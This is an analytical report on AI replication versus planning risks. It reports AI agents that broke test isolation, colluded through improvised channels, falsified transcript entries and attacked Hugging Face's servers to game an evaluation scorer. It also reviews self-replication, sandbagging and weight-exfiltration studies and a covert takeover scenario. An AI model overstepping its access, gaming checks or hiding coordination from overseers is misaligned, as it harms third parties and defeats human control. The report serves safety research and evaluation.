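| Groups of 16 succeed 15% of the time | about 90 |
| Collaboration gain doubles to 0.07 | about 86 |
| Collaboration gain halves to 0.0175 | about 13,400 |
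| Break-even rises to 25% | about 2,900 |

A break-even of 25 per cent means defenders remove agents a quarter faster, which alone raises the threshold sixfold. If the true collaboration gain is 0.035 and a laboratory measures half that, it would put the threshold at about 13,400 agents instead of 463. The estimate is therefore a poor basis for deciding how many agents are safe to run unless the gain is known fairly precisely.

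The model makes several assumptions:

- The share of the population lost in each period is constant, however large the population becomes.
- Computing power and other resources never run short.
- A successful attempt adds members in proportion to the size of the population.
- Agents do not duplicate one another's work, so twice as many do twice as much.
- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the population grows.
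- Searching a problem more deeply always resolves the same fraction of the remaining failures, while its cost multiplies with each extra level.

Crawley and Tanaka state these openly. They want a shared framework that others can improve, and say they do not aim to predict real populations precisely.

The assumption of a constant loss rate seems the least realistic. Larger populations spend more money and leave more traces, so defenders would probably find a larger share of the copies. Each doubling raises the chance of success by only about two percentage points, so if it also raised the break-even point by three, the chance of success would never reach it and there would be no threshold. Limited resources affect how long growth continues more than whether it starts.

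The paper's appendix works through three ways the assumption about duplicated work can fail. If each extra agent contributes less than the last, the threshold in the example rises to about 1,700. If the useful work levels off, perhaps because everything has to pass through one shared reviewer, the threshold is about 550, but there is none when the collaboration gain is below 0.026. If members of very large groups interfere with one another's work, the population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,600 members.

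Shared errors would be another problem. In the formula, the chance of success approaches 100 per cent as the population grows. If every copy missed the same obstacle, the chance would level off at a lower figure, and if that figure were below 20 per cent, no number of copies would be enough. Even without that limit, numbers are an inefficient substitute for ability when the collaboration gain is small. Under the formula, raising the chance of success from 10 to 50 per cent would take about 315 million agents, almost exactly Karnofsky's population.

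### One system or many

A group of copies that share findings and divide their work is hard to classify under either account. The 10,000 agents in OpenAI's run were separate copies, but they worked towards one result, and an outsider could not have told from the proof alone whether one mind or thousands had produced it. Such a group is roughly what Bostrom meant by collective superintelligence. It might even count as a single unit under Crawley and Tanaka's counting rule, so the count depends partly on how the copies are organised.

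In the illustrative case, adding agents and making each agent more able both work by raising the group's ability. Additional agents do this by collaborating, so the replication and cognition accounts overlap here. How much ability a given number of agents produces depends on how well they cooperate.

A test of one copy can miss a danger that appears only in a large group. Crawley and Tanaka propose that developers increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and measure how the group's abilities change. Developers would have to repeat this for every new model, because a more capable one could become dangerous with fewer copies. The OpenAI results that Crawley and Tanaka found on security tasks stop at 16 agents.

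## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as a test of both accounts

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and began working together. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Supporters of either account could cite the incident, because it involved many agents and most of them ran on a very capable model.

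Most of the public evidence comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. OpenAI published its own investigation and called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. Two METR staff and a scientist from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's separate report.

### How the attack came about

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

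Many of the tasks were impossible, although nobody had intended this. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30 to 40 per cent. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent. It also found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that made no progress began to explore their surroundings, and some noticed traces of other agents in a software service they all used. On 8 July one of them started leaving messages there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in. By 13 July the group had sent over 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 per agent.

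The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they found a general way to produce the correct code for any task, but they believed the automated scorer would also check the record of their work and reject any code they had obtained by cheating, so they set up large joint projects to defeat the scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained entries the agents had falsified, all in small tests.

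Agents found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and on 11 July one agent ran its own commands on the company's servers. In under 13 hours the group had administrator-level access to more than one of Hugging Face's computing clusters. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them soon took part. They joined to help the others, although they had identified the attack as outside their task.

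Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment. METR could not determine why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, when it did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

### What the outcome owed to numbers, ability and communication

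Nobody has rerun the incident with fewer agents, a weaker model or no message board, so it is only a rough test of whether replication or cognition was the driver.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its own purposes, and the group grew by recruiting agents that were already running, not by multiplying itself. New batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July supplied many of the group's later members. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) begins with the Morris worm and argues that AI models with internet access can do much the same and more. The comparison is fair for the disruption, but what spread in July was information, and in that respect the incident was closer to a self-copying prompt than to a worm.

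The number of agents still mattered. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk ruining its own task so that others could learn from the result, and a lone agent would have had nobody to pass the result to. Long-running agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. METR adds that it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were, or how much of the coordination helped the agents rather than distracted them. The group never found a general way past the scorer during the period METR studied.

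The effects of the number of agents and of communication between them can depend on each other. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack needs three separate discoveries and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of making each one.

| Agents | Chance of each discovery per agent | Do they share discoveries? | Chance that somebody can carry out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1% | Yes | 99.7% |
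| 700 | 1% | No | 0.07% |
| 10 | 1% | Yes | 0.09% |
| 700 | 0.01% | Yes | 0.03% |
| 1 | 99.9% | Not applicable | 99.7% |

The attack becomes very unlikely if the agents stop sharing, if most of them are removed, or if they lose most of their ability. A single agent could match the 700 only if it were almost certain to make every discovery. The calculation assumes that the agents' chances are independent, which overstates the large group's chances because copies of one model tend to overlook the same things. It also assumes that an agent can tell when it has found something useful, which is reasonable for hacking because a password either works or doesn't.

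The evidence on ability is less clear. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale, but it had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. This suggests that persistence and cooperation mattered more than raw intelligence, though the 95 per cent share also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. Some ordinary technical ability was clearly necessary, because the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, which a less able group might have failed to do even if it had exchanged just as many messages.

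OpenAI had already had a chance to stop its agents from communicating. They had been leaving one another notes since May, during training, and in early July their activity knocked the shared service offline. On 5 and 6 July the company restricted how agents could use the service. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages. Ordinary malware can't find a new method by itself after a repair. This gives some support to the earlier worry that AI copies might adapt to countermeasures, although these agents had no need to keep themselves running.

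Training had also encouraged unauthorised communication. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and its review found that when the tool was missing, they sometimes improvised other channels and were rewarded for the result. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Boudry's point that people still breed AI systems applies here, but the case also shows its weakness, because OpenAI was selecting for behaviour it had not noticed.

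The cognition account does not fit much better than the replication account, since no single agent did the planning. The agent closest to a leader joined about ten hours after the message board began and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of the total while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and traced work received by 9 of them back to this agent. By the time of the attack, its share of assignments had fallen to around 5 per cent, and other agents were doing more of the organising.

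The group also shared a serious mistake. The agents were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never set up, so METR believes they could have submitted the codes they had on the first day. Instead, more than a thousand agents spent days trying to get around it, and hundreds of them broke into another company in the process. Many had read the same paper about ExploitGym and drawn the same wrong conclusion. A better planner might have looked for a way to test the assumption first.

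The incident is therefore better evidence for collective ability than for either account in its pure form. OpenAI supplied the large number of agents, and communication let these fairly capable agents do more together than any could alone. Under the population threshold model, a test of 16 agents could miss this kind of effect.

### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

News coverage called all of this "rogue AI", a phrase that tends to lump together events of very different seriousness. Oliver Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut uses the Hugging Face attack as his main example and says the first two types have happened, while the other two remain hypothetical but may be near. He warns that without such distinctions, people may overreact in some ways and underreact in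 others.

The agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems, the kind of break-in that human criminals carry out every day. They also broke out, by reaching the internet from a test environment that was supposed to prevent it.

A full escape would leave an AI running beyond its developer's control, as in METR's rogue replication scenario. In July the agents ran some of their code on other companies' machines, but the models behind them kept running on OpenAI's hardware. The attack lost most of its force when the runs ended, whereas a fully escaped population would not have depended on OpenAI continuing its test.

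The incident was closer to insider infiltration than to full escape. On 19 July, a week after the main attack, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The more worrying kind of infiltration would go further, with agents secretly keeping such access for their own purposes while the company continued to rely on them.

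The two types that have occurred, breaking in and breaking out, matter less to this report's question because they are steps towards both full escape and infiltration. Full escape is the starting point of the replication account, and infiltration could give a single capable system the lasting position that the cognition account needs.

### What METR had found two months earlier

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* proposed sorting AI disasters by whether they involve a rogue deployment, which may be inside the developer's systems or elsewhere. The July agents were not a rogue deployment for most of the incident, because OpenAI had authorised them to run, although it had not authorised what they did.

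METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, had examined the internal kind and found that agents at four leading companies could plausibly start a small one. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researchers also had access to non-public information about how the companies used their models. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says such agents might pursue goals like getting more computing power.

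In one part of the work, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, an expert spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was an evil version of its model Claude and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. This is a good way to find weak points in a company's monitoring, but it is weaker evidence of whether a model would find them, because the expert used his own judgement.

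According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR thought the agents could not directly take over and lacked the strategic judgement and reliability to keep a rogue deployment going through a serious investigation. But METR also warned that agents could exploit weaknesses in monitoring, and flagged collusion as a risk.

The July incident supports much of this. The agents colluded on a scale that apparently surprised even the investigators. Their technical work was impressive, but their strategic judgement was poor, as their imaginary obstacle shows. Once OpenAI investigated seriously, it ended the relevant tests within about a day. The incident does not show how long a group trying to stay hidden would have lasted.

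### Whether the incident was halfway to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, gave a much more alarming interpretation in August 2026. Writing for herself rather than METR, she said the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover that goes through the AI company first. She was measuring from the publicly known cases of cheating six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or opened a file of answers. She did not mean that a takeover had a 50 per cent chance.

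In Cotra's scenario, agents secretly set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company and weaken the systems that should detect it. They draw in more capable models as the company builds them. The company hands more and more of its work to the agents, until they in effect control both the company and the development of their successors. By then governments and armed forces may depend on the same models, which would give the agents a way to seize power by force.

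Cotra also gave a six-month forecast that leading agents will probably be capable of establishing a covert, lasting rogue deployment by about the end of February 2027. Some readers took this as a forecast of the takeover itself, but she later clarified that it concerns only the first step. The forecast goes further than METR's finding in May, which was about a minimal deployment that a serious investigation would defeat.

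The first reason for caution is how little the investigators could examine directly. OpenAI set the scope of METR's work and could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR states that the removals it didn't disclose were unimportant to its conclusions. The investigators could not run the internal model. They had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that its report may therefore exaggerate how well the agents coordinated, which would weaken Cotra's case, or describe their deceptions too charitably, which would strengthen it.

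Other critics object to the motives that words like "rogue" imply. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert, told Scientific American that the agent was not really "running amok", and the Cybernetic Forests essay *Models Don't Go Rogue* rejects the term in its title. The agents' goal was to pass a test, which did not require them to control OpenAI afterward. The conditions were also unusual. When OpenAI later gave agents the instructions and software it uses in its products, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold.

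This objection is right about what the agents were after, but Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether or not they had any larger ambition. Many of them also worked for the group when this did not help with their own task, so "trying to pass the test" does not fully describe their behaviour. METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

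The most serious difficulty seems to be the distance from cheating to seizing power. Scale, cooperation and deception increased greatly between early 2026 and July, but there is no way to measure how much more of each a takeover needs. The later steps in Cotra's scenario also depend on people. Managers would have to delegate more while failing to notice what the agents were doing, and governments would have to rely on systems made by a company with a record of such incidents. The July agents made that trust harder to get. Cotra replies that they were hardly trying to hide from people, because they were thinking about an automated scorer, and that a future group might leave no such warning. This is a good reason to take the first step seriously, but it doesn't show that the incident covered half the distance. The six-month forecast is more useful because future tests could show it to be wrong.

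### Copies inside the developer's own data centres

Escaped copies would have to find money, hardware and somewhere to hide, but copies inside a developer's data centres would not. A rogue group there could grow just by winning over agents that the company had launched for other work, as the July group did. It could become large without spreading to new locations.

Such a group should also be easier to shut down than escaped copies, and the events of July partly support this. OpenAI ended the tests soon after it understood what was happening, and by 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with that family of models. Defenders never managed anything similar with Conficker. But on 29 July OpenAI found one more version of these models still in light use and shut it down.

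Staff took longer to notice the problem than to stop it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but they advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Unexplained bills or unfamiliar programs are weak signs of trouble at a site where tens of thousands of agents are supposed to be running.

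The group's influence could also outlast its members. The agents that regained administrator access to the shared service on 19 July were running a different internal model from the one behind most of the attack. They found and used material that earlier agents had left there. This did not require any copy to survive or any single system to carry a plan from beginning to end. Removing every copy of the first model would not have ended the group's influence unless OpenAI had also removed what those copies had left behind.

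The two feedback loops would be especially hard to separate in a company whose agents do much of its AI research. Agents that diverted computing power could use it to run more copies, to improve the next model, or both. The company would then run thousands of copies of the next model for its own work. If that model shared the group's aims, the group would become larger and more capable in a single step, and it would make little sense to ask which change had driven the other.

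A developer therefore needs to do more than count copies or study one agent at a time. In July, OpenAI was running exactly as many agents as it had ordered, and each agent's record contained only part of the plan. The evidence of a joint effort was in the messages between agents. OpenAI has since changed its rules for running such tests, but its staff had known about the message board in June and had not recognised what it meant.

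## Tests of the ability to replicate

OpenAI had started every agent in the July incident, so the incident didn't show whether the agents could have set up copies of themselves. Researchers have tested that ability since 2023, and their reports range from clear failure to claims that AI systems can already replicate. The findings seem to differ mainly because some researchers did more of the job in advance, for example by giving the agent a password or a target with no defences.

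### The first tests

The twelve ARA tasks from 2023 ranged from finding information in a computer's files to installing an open-weight model on a new server. The four simple agents that Kinniment's team tested, built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, made some progress even on tasks they could not finish. The results supported only the conclusion that these agents, running this software, were far from surviving on their own. The team warned that its tests could not rule out ARA in near-future agents, and that further training might make even existing models much more competent.

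A pass-or-fail score can't distinguish an agent that nearly succeeded from one that made no progress. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore split each task into milestones in their tests of "self-proliferation", published in March 2024. Gemini 1.0 models passed many of the milestones but seldom finished a whole task.

The team also measured how much help an agent needed. An expert picked the best of several next steps that the model had suggested, and the team added up the information in these choices. For example, choosing among four suggestions at five different points is 10 bits of help. An agent that chose at random would find the same path about once in 1,024 attempts, so ten unaided attempts would almost certainly all fail and wouldn't show how close the model was to succeeding.

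### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) was much broader. The Institute, a government body, identified four abilities a model would need to replicate in the wild: getting hold of its own weights, obtaining money or computing power, running itself on new machines, and keeping those machines without coming back under human control. It then wrote 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, to test these abilities separately. It ran the tests in a sealed environment and simulated outside services, such as payment companies, where it could.

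The best of the seven models tested, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions counted. These scores are generous, because a model passes a task if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds only 6.7 per cent of the time will score 50 per cent. With one attempt at each task, that agent would complete four in a row about once in 50,000 tries. A real agent could retry, but each failure might alert a bank or a security team.

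Models did well at tasks with clear rules, such as renting a suitable server. They all failed the identity check that financial companies use, and they struggled to keep copies running or to get past more realistic security protecting model weights.

According to the Institute, a model that can't do all the tasks in such tests probably can't replicate by itself, but one that can do them all might still be unable to combine them. A low score doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks the ability, though. Some models reported finishing tasks when they had done nothing, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

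The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes tests confirming that models can deliberately underperform when told to. An automated search of more than 2,700 transcripts found no model reasoning about doing so unprompted, though the search could have missed a model that kept its intention out of its written reasoning.

The same report tracks 11 of the 20 RepliBench families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. Much of that rise probably reflects general improvement at using computers. These are average success rates on part of the benchmark, so they aren't comparable with the earlier figure of 15 families out of 20.

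The average also does not show a weakness that matters a great deal for replication. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at running on new machines and holding on to them. A model with hypothetical success rates of 90, 90, 40 and 20 per cent in the four areas would average 60 per cent but complete all four in a row only 6.5 per cent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute thought the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

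### The claim that replication had already happened

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University announced that AI systems had crossed the "red line" of self-replication. They told agents built on two open-weight models, each with about 70 billion parameters, to make a separate running copy of themselves without human help. The agent using Meta's model succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and the one using Alibaba's in 90 per cent. In 2025 the group reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate, including some with as few as 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

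*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a response to the first paper, points out statistical gaps. With only ten trials per model, five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 24 to 76 per cent. A bigger sample would narrow that range, but the task would still be easy. The agent made its copy in a separate file system, so it didn't have to enter anyone else's machine, pay for hardware or keep the copy hidden. By this standard, an ordinary computer virus carrying a model's weights would also count as self-replicating AI, although the model would contribute nothing to its spread.

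The Fudan results seem to contradict RepliBench because the two projects simplified the task in different ways. Pan's group tested the whole job after removing most of what makes it hard. Even in the 2025 study, in which one 32-billion-parameter model succeeded 70 per cent of the time, agents had direct access to the place where the copy would go, according to Air and colleagues. The UK Institute kept more of the difficulty but tested each part separately. The same model could therefore pass the Fudan test and fail RepliBench.

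The two groups also mean different things by "replication". Pan's agents started a working copy of themselves, while RepliBench includes a harder task in which the copy must then make another copy, as well as tasks on money and persistence that affect whether a population could last. Pan's experiments at Fudan show that fairly small open-weight models can install themselves when there are no obstacles. So by 2025 installation was no longer much of a barrier, and the question was how agents would cope with the obstacles that Pan's group had removed.

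### Breaking in and copying the weights

In May 2026, Palisade Research restored one of those obstacles. Air and colleagues told agents to break into a second machine and leave a working copy of a model there, including its weights. The researchers had built each target with a single easy weakness, no defensive layers, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. They also told the agents which machine to attack.

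The table gives results for the first target. The two success rates leave out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy | Refused the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 64% | 19% | 62% |
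| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 58% | 33% | 19% |

The best-known result, a rise from 6 to 81 per cent within a year, compares Opus 4 with Opus 4.6. All of the improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took control of the target every time, but then usually failed to move the weights or get them running. The targets were too easy to show any progress the Claude models had made at hacking, so the rise mainly shows that newer models are much better at installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine.

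The Claude models have no access to their own weights, so they installed the weights of the larger Qwen model instead. Only the open-weight models copied their own weights, and the best of them succeeded a third of the time.

Leaving out refusals makes sense in a test of ability, but it can greatly raise the measured success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse and in 15 per cent of all its runs. Refusals offer little protection with open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing.

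A run counted as a success once the new copy answered requests. Air and colleagues tested separately whether a copy could go on to make another. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate, however, fell from 19 per cent at the first step to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third, where the researchers used different targets. At these rates, if each copy had only one attempt, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

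Outside experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI getting out of control on its own. This is a weak objection to the experiment, which tested whether agents could spread when told to, because a criminal could give them the same instruction. The limitations that Air and colleagues list are a better reason for caution. The copies need powerful graphics processors, which only a small fraction of servers on the internet have. The researchers think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable, and they didn't test this.

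### A worm that worked out its own methods

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm that also had to find its targets. The researchers, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow, built the prototype around an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics processor. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They had given each machine a security weakness that is common in real systems.

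In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm gained high-level access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. (The paper says it broke into 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70 per cent. The higher figure matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses the worm had identified.) The longest line of descent reached seven generations, and the average was about five. Five generations in which each copy produced 1.5 successors would give about the same total. We can't infer the worm's reproduction number on a defended network from this, because people there would be removing copies.

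The number of infected machines also overstates the number of copies, because machines without a graphics processor couldn't run the model. They extended the worm's reach but relied on a better-equipped machine to run it for them. By Crawley and Tanaka's counting rule, one such machine and the machines that relied on it might count as a single unit. If the connection between them had been cut, the machines without a graphics processor couldn't have worked out anything new.

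The most important result is that this worm devised an approach for each machine it met, whereas one repair could have stopped Slammer everywhere. It also used public security notices to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended. This is the first good evidence for the earlier worry that AI copies could find another way in after a repair. However, the worm met machines with different weaknesses and did not face a defender who was fixing them.

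According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the experiment is stronger evidence of autonomous adaptation than of covert operation. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and Guan and colleagues chose not to make the worm stealthy. The paper adds that defenders could still interrupt the worm's spread by fixing vulnerabilities, isolating machines and cancelling stolen passwords.

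The 62 per cent figure is too high for a well-run network because of the planted weaknesses, but it might be too low for a determined attacker because of the built-in limits on the worm's spread.

Guan and colleagues attribute much of the worm's success to the software they built around the model, which supplied technical knowledge that a small model lacks. Earlier researchers had dismissed models of this size as too weak to be a serious threat. The experiment shows what a system can do after experts have designed it to spread. A model that escaped by itself would need to bring such software with it or write its own. Still, the result shows that testing a model with basic software is not enough to conclude that it is harmless.

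### Small models on cheap devices

Palisade's copies and the Toronto worm needed machines with powerful graphics processors. Zhou and Freeman wanted to know whether a replicator could run without such processors. Their study for Anthropic, published on 12 October 2026, includes several separate experiments, and no single model passed them all.

In an installation test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the Android TV boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes 21 minutes. The agents in OpenAI's mathematics run wrote about a hundred times as fast.

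The experiment closest to real replication used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, directed a program that spread to all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38 to 96 per cent. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that no other open-weight model in the test completed the whole cycle, and that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to hold it.

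The models small enough to run on cheap devices could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to string them together. The only model that completed the copying was too large for those devices. The researchers acknowledge that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They also call the results on the simulated network an upper bound, because of the missing passwords.

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Another of their results suggests that a population of copies might improve even without a better model. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. An ordinary worm cannot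 pass on what it has learned in this way. Notes recovered from an infected device might also help defenders, although nobody appears to have tested that.

Besides the objections about instructions and passwords, Gregory Kurtzer argued that the programs showed no agency because Anthropic's own testing software had launched them. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar doubts, according to The Dispute Index, but the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

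Kurtzer is right that the experiments did not demonstrate self-replication on household devices. The researchers don't claim that they did, though a title about how AI models "may be capable of self-replicating" makes it easy to think so. His point about agency matters less, because the Morris worm and Slammer spread even though a person had to launch them too.

Saxton tried something similar at home, running a 1-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls the lights. The model was allowed to operate three devices. It followed its instructions at first, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. One evening with one tiny model is very little evidence about replication, but it illustrates that a model can run on cheap hardware and still be too unreliable to do anything useful there.

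### Whether the tests measure replication

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) rates 19 studies on construct validity, content validity (whether a test covers all of the ability it is named after) and external validity (whether its results would hold in the real world). Three of its authors rated each study separately and settled disagreements by majority vote.

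The review rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", its lowest grade. The two studies it assessed had conflicting results, much as the Fudan experiments and RepliBench do. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include the three experiments from 2026.

By the same standards, the new experiments seem to have better content validity than the earlier ones, because each combines steps that RepliBench tested separately. Their construct validity is more mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 installs an Alibaba model on another machine, it shows a skill that replication requires, but it does not replicate itself. The Toronto worm experiment tested a whole system, including the parts that people designed, and the same model might have failed with different software.

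External validity is poor in all of these tests. Researchers chose or built every target, planted the weaknesses, and made sure the machines could run at least some copies. The review found poor external validity in all 19 studies, including those on other abilities, and suggests that high external validity may be impossible to achieve responsibly for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of replication, for example, would mean releasing a self-copying AI on the internet.

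None of the 2026 experiments was designed to test whether models would replicate without being instructed to. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously. Other researchers have provoked attempts by putting models under unusual pressure. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to suitable systems and came under operational pressure. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after being trained on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5 per cent. Given such results, it is unwise to rely on models having no inclination to replicate, but the experiments didn't measure how often such situations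 would arise in ordinary use.

### Growth while someone is removing the copies

None of these experiments measured whether a population could keep growing while defenders found and removed its members. RepliBench comes closest, but its persistence tasks test a skill and don't track a population over time. The Toronto runs lasted a week, but a slowly spreading population might need months to grow large, and defenders would be learning about it the whole time.

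Palisade's figures show how much this gap matters. Suppose a copy makes one attempt an hour and each attempt has a 9 per cent chance of success, the rate at the second step of the chain. It would have to survive about 11 hours to produce one successor on average. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. A copy that lasted that long would make 240 attempts and produce about 22 successors, so the population would grow exponentially.

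But that calculation assumes an endless supply of machines like the ones Palisade built. If only one in a thousand of the machines a copy tried were like that, R would be about 0.02 and the population would die out almost immediately, even with the same laboratory success rate. None of the tests measured the supply of suitable machines. How quickly copies are removed could make just as large a difference.

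Researchers could learn more by running a contained network like the one in Toronto, adding defenders who remove copies and repair weaknesses, and measuring whether R stays above 1. How often R recovered after a countermeasure would be more informative, because the argument that escaped copies could become unstoppable depends on repeated recovery. The UK AI Security Institute has named end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as a direction for future work, and has begun building simulated AI laboratories with realistic security measures. Even in a good test, the results would still depend on the defenders, since a population that beat a small security team might fail against a team with the best AI tools available.

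## Tests of the ability to plan and to improve AI

Researchers can check whether an agent has installed a copy of itself by seeing whether the copy runs. They have no comparable check for superior planning, because a plan is superior only in comparison with opponents' plans, and in the cognition account those opponents are governments, companies and other AI systems acting over months or years. No existing test recreates that competition, so researchers measure abilities that a superior planner would presumably have, such as finishing long tasks, speeding up AI research and achieving its goals among other agents.

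It is hard to tell how much a system has improved when one of these scores rises. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a unit of AI ability that works like the degree Celsius, which is always the same amount of extra heat. Unlike tests of planning, models of an intelligence explosion can avoid this problem by counting AI researchers.

### How long a task a model can finish

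The best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time, and finds where it crosses 50 per cent. One way to write such a curve is:

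p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, for illustration, that h is 16 hours and that the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a fifth as long. Then k is about 0.86, and the curve gives these figures:

| Human working time | Chance of success |
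|---|---|
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 160 hours (four weeks) | 12% |
| 1,000 hours (about six months) | 3% |

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, not to how long the model works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee might need much less than 16 hours for the same job.

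The time horizon suits the cognition account because a model can't get a long one just by being easy to copy. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a thousand copies of a model could do them in an hour. Debugging a complicated program can count as a long task because each repair may reveal the next fault.

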